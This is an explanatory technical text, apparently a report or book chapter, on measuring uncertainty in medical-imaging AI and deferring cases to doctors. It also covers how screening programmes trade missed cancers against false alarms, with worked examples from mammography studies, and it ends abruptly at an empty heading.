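A network's answer can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous. A faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung, and more training would not help the network tell which. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training cases, as when a network trained on adults receives a child's X-ray, and training on more such cases could reduce it. An ambiguous image calls for another test, but if the image is unlike the training cases, the doctor should ignore the network's score and read the image without it.

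### Comparing several answers to one image

A deep ensemble, made up of networks of one design with different random starting weights, can help to separate the two. The training labels pull all the networks towards similar answers on familiar images, but nothing does so on unfamiliar ones, where the scores may scatter. Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a score p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

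It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and has a maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The table shows two images with the same average score from four networks.

| Scores from four networks | Entropy of the average score | Average of the four entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The difference in the last column separates these images, while the entropy of the average prediction does not. The difference is large only when the networks' predictions contradict one another, which suggests that the training data lacked similar cases.

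Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less because it imitates a group of networks with a single one. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's features at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image several times, the scores vary, and they can use the spread to measure uncertainty. A method called SWAG instead records the weights at many points during one training run and draws new sets of weights from around their average.

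### Detecting unfamiliar images

Developers can also check whether an image is unfamiliar before they look at the diagnosis. One common method records the network's internal features for the training images and measures how far a new image's features f lie from their average μ:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the image's value and the training average. If the training values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 25 lies 7.5 standard deviations away, and the software can refuse to score it.

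Flagging unusual images works best for gross errors, such as a scan of the wrong organ. It can flag an image because of a pacemaker that doesn't affect the diagnosis, or miss a rare tumour in an otherwise typical breast. A diagnostic network may also discard the features that would reveal a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues detected scanner changes with a separate network, which is less likely to discard those features, but they tested it on batches of 250 examinations, and a single image provides far less evidence.

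### Lists of diagnoses with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a list of possible diagnoses. It guarantees that the list will contain the correct diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, known as the coverage. With 99 calibration images and a coverage of 90%, it works as follows.

1. Run the network on 99 images that it has not trained on and whose diagnoses are known.
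2. For each image, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the softmax output for the correct diagnosis. A high s means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, q.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 − p is no greater than q.

If q is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with an output of at least 0.15. If the network outputs 0.67 for melanoma, 0.24 for a mole and 0.09 for a wart-like growth, the list contains melanoma and mole. If the outputs are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the list contains only melanoma.

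The proof needs no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a poor one, although its lists will be longer. If the new patient's case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its s, which is still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no greater than q and the right diagnosis is on the list. For n calibration images and coverage 1 − α, the cut-off is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

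The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. With only 99 calibration images, a particular clinic's coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee doesn't hold separately for lists with only one diagnosis, so a clinic can't rely on it if it lets the network decide those cases and defers the rest to a doctor. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a list of all three possible diagnoses, which can't be wrong, and the other 500 get one diagnosis each. Coverage of 90% allows 100 wrong lists, all of which would be single diagnoses, so the network could be wrong in a fifth of the cases it decides.

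Average coverage can also be high when the lists fail on a rare disease. If 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, the lists could omit it for all 20 and still reach 90% coverage by including the right diagnosis for 900 of the other 980. Calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only calibration images of that diagnosis, partly solves this. Melanoma then appears on the lists of 90% of melanoma patients, on average. But collecting 99 cancers for calibration would take about 16,500 screening examinations at a rate of six cancers per 1,000 women. The lists also often grow longer, because a low cut-off for melanoma adds it to the lists of many people with harmless moles. And the coverage is still an average over all melanomas, so it may be much lower for those under the nails.

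All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so a scanner upgrade can void them without warning. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), in its review of earlier research, notes that conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear when clinical data shift. Hospitals also can't easily add the method to the products they buy. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, which applies the method to a CNN that outlines organs, notes that it can't be used directly with commercial systems because it relies on softmax outputs.

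### How many errors does deferral remove?

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a measure of uncertainty identifies the cases a network is likely to get wrong. Researchers rank the test cases by uncertainty, defer the most uncertain, and plot the error rate among the rest (the risk) against the share of cases the network still answers (the coverage). If the measure is useful, the risk falls as the network answers fewer cases.

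In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a ResNet-50 CNN assessed MRI scans for brain tumours. Its accuracy was 96.4% on all scans and 98.0% when it deferred the 5% with the highest entropy. For every 1,000 scans, deferring 50 would remove about 17 of 36 errors. This is a good use of a doctor's time, but about 19 errors would remain among the scans that no doctor checked.

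Monte Carlo dropout did much worse on photographs of the retina. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained ResNet-50 CNNs to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres, using a collection of 101,442 images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images left after deferral. It rose as they deferred more images when they chose them by SWAG or by how close the plain softmax score was to 0.5. It fell when they used Monte Carlo dropout, so that method deferred the wrong images. One of the two studies measured spread by entropy and the other by variance, which may explain part of the contradiction.

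The plain score worked on images from the same collection as the training data. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, only SWAG and a network with a learned range of values for each weight still worked as intended. They then tested the networks on real photographs from a camera absent from the training data, but none classified these well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful. In that situation, the clinic should defer all the images, so ranking them by uncertainty is no use.

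The thresholds were also hard to set. Most uncertainty values lay close to zero, and a small change in the threshold could defer every image.

In screening, a risk-coverage curve needs a separate count of missed cancers. So few of the women screened have cancer that even a network that cleared everyone would show a low error rate at every level of deferral.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes Dutch researchers' test of a deep neural network on 41,469 old screening examinations. The network decided alone when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its average score for the most suspicious region, was low. This covered 38% of the examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers used half of the data to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. The strategy would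 have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, with almost the same recall rate.

The network's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it decided and 0.87 on those it deferred, so the entropy separated easier from harder images. Cancer was about as common in the decided examinations (9.8 per 1,000) as in the deferred ones (8.6 per 1,000), so the entropy did not indicate which women had cancer. The network was more likely to defer examinations of younger women with dense breasts.

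### Learning whether the doctor would do better

In 1970, Chow analysed classifiers that may decline to answer. Under the basic rule, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral carries a penalty of 0.1, the network should defer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. But this rule treats every deferral alike, even if the doctor would also be wrong. In learned deferral, a program uses past cases to predict whether the network or the doctor is more likely to be right.

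*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, the best-known medical version, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC doesn't use the image or alter the diagnostic network, so a hospital could in principle add it to a commercial product. For each past case, it needs the network's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how often each score occurs among ill and healthy patients whom the doctor flagged or cleared.

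Consider a score z below the threshold, so the network would clear the patient. Deferral changes the result only if the doctor would flag the patient. This is a gain for an ill patient and a loss for a healthy one. If sensitivity has weight λ and specificity has weight 1 − λ, the advantage of deferring is

A(z) = λ P(z, doctor flags | ill) − (1 − λ) P(z, doctor flags | healthy)

CoDoC defers to the doctor when A(z), the advantage of deferring at score z, is positive. Suppose z is below the threshold, so the network would clear the patient, and 5% of all ill patients have a score near z and are flagged by the doctor, compared with 1% of all healthy patients. The advantage is the first percentage multiplied by λ, minus the second multiplied by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, this is 0.025 − 0.005 = 0.02, so CoDoC defers. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.005 − 0.009 = −0.004, so the network's decision stands. Above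 the threshold, the same reasoning applies to patients whom the doctor would clear.

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC using a Google deep-learning mammography system and the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
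| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When tuned for specificity, CoDoC beat double reading on both sensitivity and specificity and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination. The version tuned for sensitivity was less clearly better, because its specificity was one percentage point lower than that of double reading, or ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers counted this as no worse because their test allowed a drop of up to five points.

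CoDoC also worked at an American screening centre where the network alone did worse than in Britain. It had to be set up with examples from that centre, and the main test used 8,783 local examinations for this. A hospital that keeps good records could realistically provide that many, but the need for local examples makes CoDoC a poor defence against a change that nobody has noticed.

In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved specificity for three commercial chest X-ray products but not for the two most accurate ones. Even when the researchers let it defer to radiologists in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases, it gained almost nothing with those two products. Their scores contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped much.

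Later tests have had mixed results. Wundram and Baumgartner trained two learned-deferral systems on their retinal images. One showed shortcut learning, deferring mostly images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Both systems were very sensitive to the penalty assigned to a deferral, and they did worse than the better uncertainty measures on noisy images.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, whereas earlier studies had mostly simulated the doctors. Ordinary learned deferral, in which a program chooses between the AI and the radiologist, was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone and about the same as the radiologists (91.9%). Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the program could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's advice. However, the program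 did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as fluid around the lungs, so it had learned which findings to leave to whom, and the result is no evidence that it could recognise a difficult image. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, so results might differ at a hospital with a single radiologist on duty.

Deferring more cases isn't always safer. In ultrasound, Konuk, Welch and colleagues found that the performance of each combined system of network and doctors peaked at a certain number of referrals and then fell. Past that point, doctors receive cases that the network reads more accurately than they do. Simulations also assume that doctors read deferred cases as they would without AI, but in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians left more patients untreated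 when told that the AI had deferred.

### Three zones on a mammogram

Software can also use uncertainty to guide radiologists who still read every image. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a study that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. Their software places each mammogram in a rule-in zone, where a positive AI result is reliable, a rule-out zone, where a negative result is reliable, or an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall does not describe the network's architecture.

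Readers had a mean sensitivity of 95% with the three zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. The article's summary gives the sensitivity with the three zones as 93%. The negative predictive values, in the same order, were 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly.

The gain in sensitivity is large on either figure, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that about a third of the mammograms the readers cleared unaided came from women with cancer. In a screening programme, fewer than one in 100 would. Hall doesn't say how many readers or cases there were. All three sensitivities would be consistent with 60 readings of cancers in total, for example by three readers with 20 cancers each, and the difference between 93% and 95% would then be a single reading.

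A small reader study like this can show that the zones change radiologists' decisions, but not how many more cancers a screening service would find. It is a reasonable basis for a larger study. It also has little power to detect a rise in false alarms, so the lack of a significant difference in specificity is weak evidence that they didn't increase. If readers had only become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, sensitivity would rise while the AUC stayed the same. Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests in more diverse populations.

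*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) modelled such zones with data from radiologists and Transpara, the CNN-based product. It concluded that the zones can improve radiologists' performance even when the AI is no more accurate than the radiologists, if the AI is especially reliable at the extremes of its scale.

### Errors that never reach the doctor

The main objection to deferral is that it can't catch confident errors, which are often the most dangerous. The Dutch strategy would have missed one cancer that the original screening found, in a 52-year-old woman. Only one of the two radiologists had seen anything suspicious, and the woman was recalled after arbitration. The network's score was below the recall threshold and its uncertainty was low, so under the Dutch strategy no radiologist would have looked at her mammogram.

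Shortcuts produce errors of this kind. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues built gave extreme scores partly because of letters at the edge of the X-ray. Ten networks trained on the same images could all learn to use the same letters, and their agreement would look like certainty. Even models from different developers share mistakes. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) used CT slices with lung nodules to test models that process both images and text. Four of these models all missed the nodule in the same 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent.

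Supporters of deferral can reply that it should be compared with current practice, in which doctors also miss cancers. By that standard the Dutch and British results are encouraging, but both come from old images similar to those used to set the thresholds. If a new scanner or an unrecognised subtype causes the network to make confident errors, it may not defer any more cases than before. To find such errors before patients return with symptoms, a clinic would need doctors to read a random sample of the cases the network would otherwise decide alone.

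## How is a missed disease weighed against a false alarm?

Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed disease. Kheiron made such a choice in Scotland when it reset Mia's thresholds, which removed 16,012 false alarms but caused Mia to miss 21 more cancers. Decision theory can turn such a judgement into a threshold, but patients, doctors or the people who run a screening programme have to make the judgement first.

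### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of disease. If the doctor does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the harm of a false negative. If the doctor acts, for instance by ordering a biopsy, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the harm of a false alarm. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

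If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging disease is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so setting it doesn't require putting a monetary value on a life.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a person's risk threshold how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 5%, he would consider a miss 19 times as bad.

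The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach in the 1970s. In their version, C_FN is the benefit an ill person would get from treatment, and C_FP is the harm treatment would do to a healthy one. The threshold therefore depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented one in five, the threshold would fall to 5%.

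In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to the decision whether to test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold. A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If a patient's probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, a doctor who treats above 50% would treat either way and has no reason to order the test.

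### Does the threshold need a true probability?

The rule compares a probability with a fixed number, so it goes wrong if the network's score is poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy he needs.

The error can also go the other way. A mammography network might be calibrated on equal numbers of women with and without cancer, then used in a programme where 0.6% have it. By the prevalence correction described earlier, a true risk of 2% corresponds to a raw score of 0.77. A clinic that applied the 2% threshold to the raw scores would be treating a missed cancer as about 8,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

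A network that only ranks patients can still be used if the clinic knows what happened to enough past patients. The clinic starts with the highest scores and lowers the threshold in steps, counting the extra cancers and extra false alarms at each one. If a miss is worth 50 false alarms, it stops when the next step would add more than 50 false alarms per cancer. On the ROC curve, this is the point where

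slope = [(1 − π) / π] × (C_FP / C_FN)

and π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.6% the slope is 3.3, so each extra percentage point of false positives has to bring at least 3.3 points of sensitivity.

A ranking is also enough to choose whom to call when capacity is fixed. A clinic that can assess 500 women a month can call the 500 with the highest scores. But without data on outcomes, it can't tell whether the lowest-scoring of them were worth calling, or whether it should have increased its capacity.

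Some developers choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. This implicitly sets how many false alarms count as much as one miss, and the number depends on prevalence. When 0.6% of women have cancer, those without it outnumber those with it by 166 to one, so one miss counts as much as 166 false alarms. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, one miss counts as much as nine false alarms.

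### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to compare whole tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They calculate a test's net benefit, which is its true positives minus its false positives, after converting the false positives into the same unit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold probability. The last factor is C_FP / C_FN, so at a threshold of 10%, nine false positives offset one true positive.

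Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with men who have a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of every 100 such men, ten have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A further test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% would find four of the ten and wrongly flag nine other men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 cancers per 100 men. Taking a biopsy from all 100 men finds all ten cancers but includes 90 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is 10 − 90/9 = 0. At a threshold of 2%, each false alarm subtracts 1/49 instead of 1/9, so the net benefit is 3.8 for the test and 8.2 for biopsy for everyone.

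A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with lines for acting on everyone and on no one for comparison. A test is worth using if it has the highest line across the range of thresholds that sensible patients and doctors might choose. A network with a better AUC can have a lower line than another network because poor calibration puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

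### Three ways to read 45,444 mammograms

The Scottish evaluation of Mia, a deep-learning system of unspecified design, provides the counts needed to compare missed cancers with false alarms. It covered 45,444 examinations, in which the screening service had found 303 cancers.

| | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 261 | 2,185 | |
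| Mia, reset thresholds | 277 | 5,619 | 215 |
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 | 21,631 | 762 |
| Flagging every woman | 303 | 45,141 | 4,702 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. If a missed cancer is worth fewer than 215 false alarms, the first reader is the best option. Mia with its reset thresholds is best between 215 and 762, and the preset threshold is best between 762 and 4,702. Flagging everyone is best only above 4,702. The next table gives the net benefit as a number of cancers, without dividing by n.

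| One miss is worth | Threshold probability | First reader | Mia, reset | Mia, preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% | 217 | 165 | −135 |
| 400 false alarms | 0.25% | 256 | 263 | 244 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.10% | 259 | 271 | 276 |

The first row shows why a positive predictive value can mislead. With Mia's thresholds reset, 4.7% of the women it flagged had cancer. That is well above the 2% threshold, yet Mia did worse than the reader. It flagged 3,450 more women than the reader did and found only 16 more cancers, or one for every 216 extra women flagged.

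A difference of 16 cancers could also be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that decision-makers should choose the option with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That is reasonable when a choice can't wait. But if Mia's true advantage were five cancers, each extra cancer found would come with nearly 700 more false alarms, and a programme might want more data before committing.

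How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. In Scotland, the first reader's opinion was subject to review by a second reader and an arbitrator before any recall. If arbitration dismissed most of Mia's extra flags, each would take a few minutes of a radiologist's time, and several hundred might be acceptable to find one cancer. If every flag led to a recall, the recall rate would be 13.0%, well above the British programme's 9% limit.

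### Misses that nobody counts

All these figures leave out the cancers the service missed. People who test positive get further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, while those who test negative go home, so researchers learn of most false alarms but only some of the misses. This is called verification bias. Suppose 100 people in a screened population have a disease and a test finds 70 of them. If only 10 of the other 30 are found during the study, the test's sensitivity appears to be 70 out of 80, or 88%, when it is really 70%.

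Longer follow-up reduces the bias. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, reported 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a negative screen, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. A study that stopped after one year would have found less than a fifth of the three-year total.

The bias can also work against a new system. If Mia flagged a cancer that both readers had overlooked, the first table counts it as a false alarm. With its reset thresholds, Mia flagged 47 of the interval cancers. Counting these as detected cancers gives Mia 324 cancers and 5,572 false alarms. If the first reader flagged none of the interval cancers, the number of false alarms per extra cancer falls from 215 to 54.

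That figure is probably too favourable, because recalling a woman doesn't guarantee that doctors will find her tumour. Radiologists had reviewed only 24 of the 47 mammograms, and they saw nothing in 17 and a possible or clear tumour in seven. If only those seven are counted, the figure rises to 149.

### What do the two errors cost a patient?

A miss delays treatment and may give a curable cancer time to spread. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* reports that interval cancers, which appear between screenings, have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In the Scottish data, 43% of interval cancers were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 14% of those found at screening. But fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screenings, even when mammograms are read well, so the difference in prognosis overstates the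 harm of a miss.

A false alarm causes anxiety and leads to further tests, sometimes including a biopsy. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that women who have had a false alarm are less likely to attend later screenings, even though their long-term risk of breast cancer is higher than average. Recalls also take up appointments, which can lengthen the wait for women who do have cancer.

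*Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, puts some of these harms on a common scale, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Healthy women of screening age score about 0.94. A positive mammogram lowers the score by 0.07 while the woman waits for further tests, and by 0.03 to 0.04 after she learns it was a false alarm. A cancer diagnosis lowers it by 0.08 before treatment starts, so the wait for tests is almost as distressing as the diagnosis, though much shorter.

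With some assumptions, these numbers can be used to compare the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm. Suppose the wait lasts three weeks and the after-effect, at 0.03, lasts six months. A woman who has a false alarm then loses the equivalent of seven days in full health. If finding a cancer at screening adds an average of one healthy year, a miss does as much harm as about 50 false alarms. If the after-effect fades within a month, the figure is about 150. The evidence on the after-effect is weak, according to the review, and neither figure includes money or clinic time.

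### When is finding more cancer not a gain?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* points out that this differs from a false alarm because the biopsy correctly finds disease. The patient may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of medication that she doesn't need, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life.

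No test can identify an overdiagnosed patient, so researchers estimate how many there are from whole populations. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) simulated populations with and without screening and counted the extra cases in the screened population. They studied ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Doctors always treat DCIS when they find it, so every overdiagnosed case leads to overtreatment, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*. Overdiagnosis is more likely in older women because a slow disease has less time to harm them.

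Lowering a threshold tends to find more of these cases. Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues, in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests*, compared 80 English screening units with different recall rates. They counted invasive cancers and high-grade DCIS as serious, and low- and intermediate-grade DCIS separately. At a woman's first screening, their model for serious cancers found per 1,000 women is

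detection = 6.41 × (1 − 0.52ˣ)

where x is the recall rate in per cent. The curve flattens quickly. Detection of the milder DCIS showed no sign of levelling off and rose by 0.12 per 1,000 for every extra point of recall. By this model, raising the recall rate from 5% to 10% would find 0.23 more serious cancers per 1,000 women, along with 0.6 more cases of milder DCIS and 49 more false alarms.

Blanks and colleagues assumed in their model that units with high recall rates are more cautious rather than less skilled, but they could not test this directly. The model also describes human readers, and a network might detect different tumours. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every extra cancer detected as a success. If four of Mia's 16 extra cancers would never have caused harm, the number of false alarms for each useful detection rises from 215 to 286, before counting the harm of treating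 the other four.

### The exchange rate behind a recall target

Screening programmes rarely state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one cancer, but their recall targets imply an answer. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in the Netherlands, where the target recall rate is below 2.5%. During their ordinary work, 21 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, giving 40,829 ratings in total. The researchers followed the women for two years, then calculated what would happen if the radiologists recalled more or fewer of them.

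The radiologists flagged 2.26% of the examinations. Flagging half a percentage point more would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, with about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Flagging half a point less would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 and avoid about 18 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. By keeping the rate at 2.26%, the Dutch are acting as though one missed cancer were as bad as between 18 and 35 false alarms.

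Van der Waal and colleagues instead base their conclusion on the curve of cancers against flagged examinations. It bends most sharply just below the current rate, which they take as a sign that the balance is about right. Returns begin to diminish at the bend, but a programme that gives more weight to missed cancers could reasonably flag more examinations. The researchers describe the final choice as a matter of policy.

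When few women are recalled, raising the recall rate causes far fewer false alarms for each extra cancer found. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares screening in the Netherlands, where recall was once very low, between 1997–2006 and 2007–2016. The recall rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8% and detection from 5.0 to 6.6 cancers per 1,000, or about nine extra false alarms per extra cancer. Some of the increase in detection probably came from the switch to digital mammography and from breast cancer becoming more common.

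In England, Blanks and colleagues estimate that repeat screenings detect 95% of the serious cancers they could possibly find at a recall rate of 2.6%, and 99% at 4.0%. Going from 95% to 99% adds 45 false alarms for each extra serious cancer detected, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 317. ecancer reports a British estimate that 80 to 84 extra recalls would prevent one interval cancer.

Other countries have chosen very different trade-offs. The recommended upper limit in the United States is 12%, and in European programmes the share of repeat screenings with a positive result has ranged from 1.4% to 9.6%. Differences in the women's ages and in the interval between screenings explain some of the variation. Blanks and colleagues think most of the difference between the Dutch, British and American rates reflects how much each country values avoiding false alarms.

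### How many false alarms would patients accept?

Patients often accept more false alarms than screening programmes allow. In an American survey of 479 women, 63% thought 500 or more false alarms per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. Women who had experienced a false alarm were just as tolerant.

These figures are per life saved, and many women whose cancer is missed at one screening survive. If one missed cancer in ten led to a death, a tolerance of 500 false alarms per life saved would equal 50 per missed cancer, too few to justify Mia's reset thresholds on the original count. A tolerance of 10,000 would equal 1,000 per missed cancer, enough to justify even the preset threshold.

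Surveys that ask about one harm at a time don't require people to make trade-offs. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 British adults to choose repeatedly between two imaginary screening programmes and no screening. Participants saw each programme's numbers of cancers, deaths, overdiagnoses, false positives and false negatives per 1,000 people over a lifetime. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave to each outcome.

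Deaths carried the most weight, with the weights implying that one death was as bad as more than 100 false positives and one false negative about as bad as ten. Because deaths were listed separately, the weight for a false negative covers only the other harms of a miss. If one miss in ten again leads to a death, a miss is roughly as bad as 25 false positives in all, which is within the range implied by Dutch practice. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

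Participants were also more sharply divided than the average suggests. About two thirds strongly preferred screening and would probably have chosen it even if it prevented no deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. Participants treated an overdiagnosis as only three to six times as bad as a false positive, although an overdiagnosis can lead to unnecessary surgery. Dennison and colleagues suspect that some people didn't understand overdiagnosis, and most participants found the choices difficult.

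Research on AI screening has not settled how patients weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a similar experiment in Australia, described the AI only as more or less accurate than radiologists, so it can show how much women care about accuracy, but not whether they would rather have fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

### A different disease, a different balance

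The trade-off between missed disease and false alarms in mammography doesn't carry over to other diseases. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, so Vickers and colleagues consider a risk threshold of 2% or 3% hard to justify and 20% the highest anyone should use. A skin biopsy is far safer, so a threshold of 2% might be sensible. Preferences also differ between patients, even for the same disease. A father of young children may want a biopsy at a level of risk that an older man would prefer to monitor.

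In diabetic eye disease, a false alarm usually leads to a closer, non-invasive examination by an eye specialist, while a miss can lead to loss of sight. This favours a low threshold. But the disease usually develops over years and programmes screen patients regularly, so a mild case missed once will often be caught the next time. Missing disease that already threatens sight is much more serious. A network that reports only "disease" or "no disease" gives both misses the same weight, so a clinic may need a separate, lower threshold for the advanced form.

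## Do trials show that fewer cancers are missed?

Most of the results so far come from old images, where the AI's answer could not affect anyone's care. If the AI flags a woman whom two radiologists cleared years ago, and no cancer appears later, nobody can go back and examine her. In a prospective study, doctors act on what the AI flags, so researchers can count both the cancers found as a result and those that turn up later.

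Most of the evidence on AI in mammogram reading comes from four large prospective studies. In all of them, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Only the Swedish MASAI trial has compared how many cancers radiologists missed with and without AI.

### More cancers found, or fewer missed?

Suppose a programme finds 64 cancers per 10,000 women with AI and 50 without it. Some of the 14 extra cancers might otherwise have caused symptoms within a year or two, others might have caused none before the next routine screening found them, and a few might be overdiagnoses. The detection rate includes all of these. The number of interval cancers falls only if AI catches tumours that would have caused symptoms before the next screening, so it is the better measure of whether a programme misses fewer cancers.

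Counting interval cancers overstates the number of reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing suspicious in the other 82. Catching every visible sign at screening would therefore have reduced the number of interval cancers by about a third. Software might do better if it detects signs that people can't see.

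Kristina Lång of Lund University, who leads MASAI, first tested the idea on old images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a deep-learning system on the mammograms that preceded 429 interval cancers, and two radiologists checked whether it had marked the right place. This kind of study can show that software would have flagged a tumour, but not that doctors would have believed the software and recalled the woman.

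### What can a non-inferiority trial conclude?

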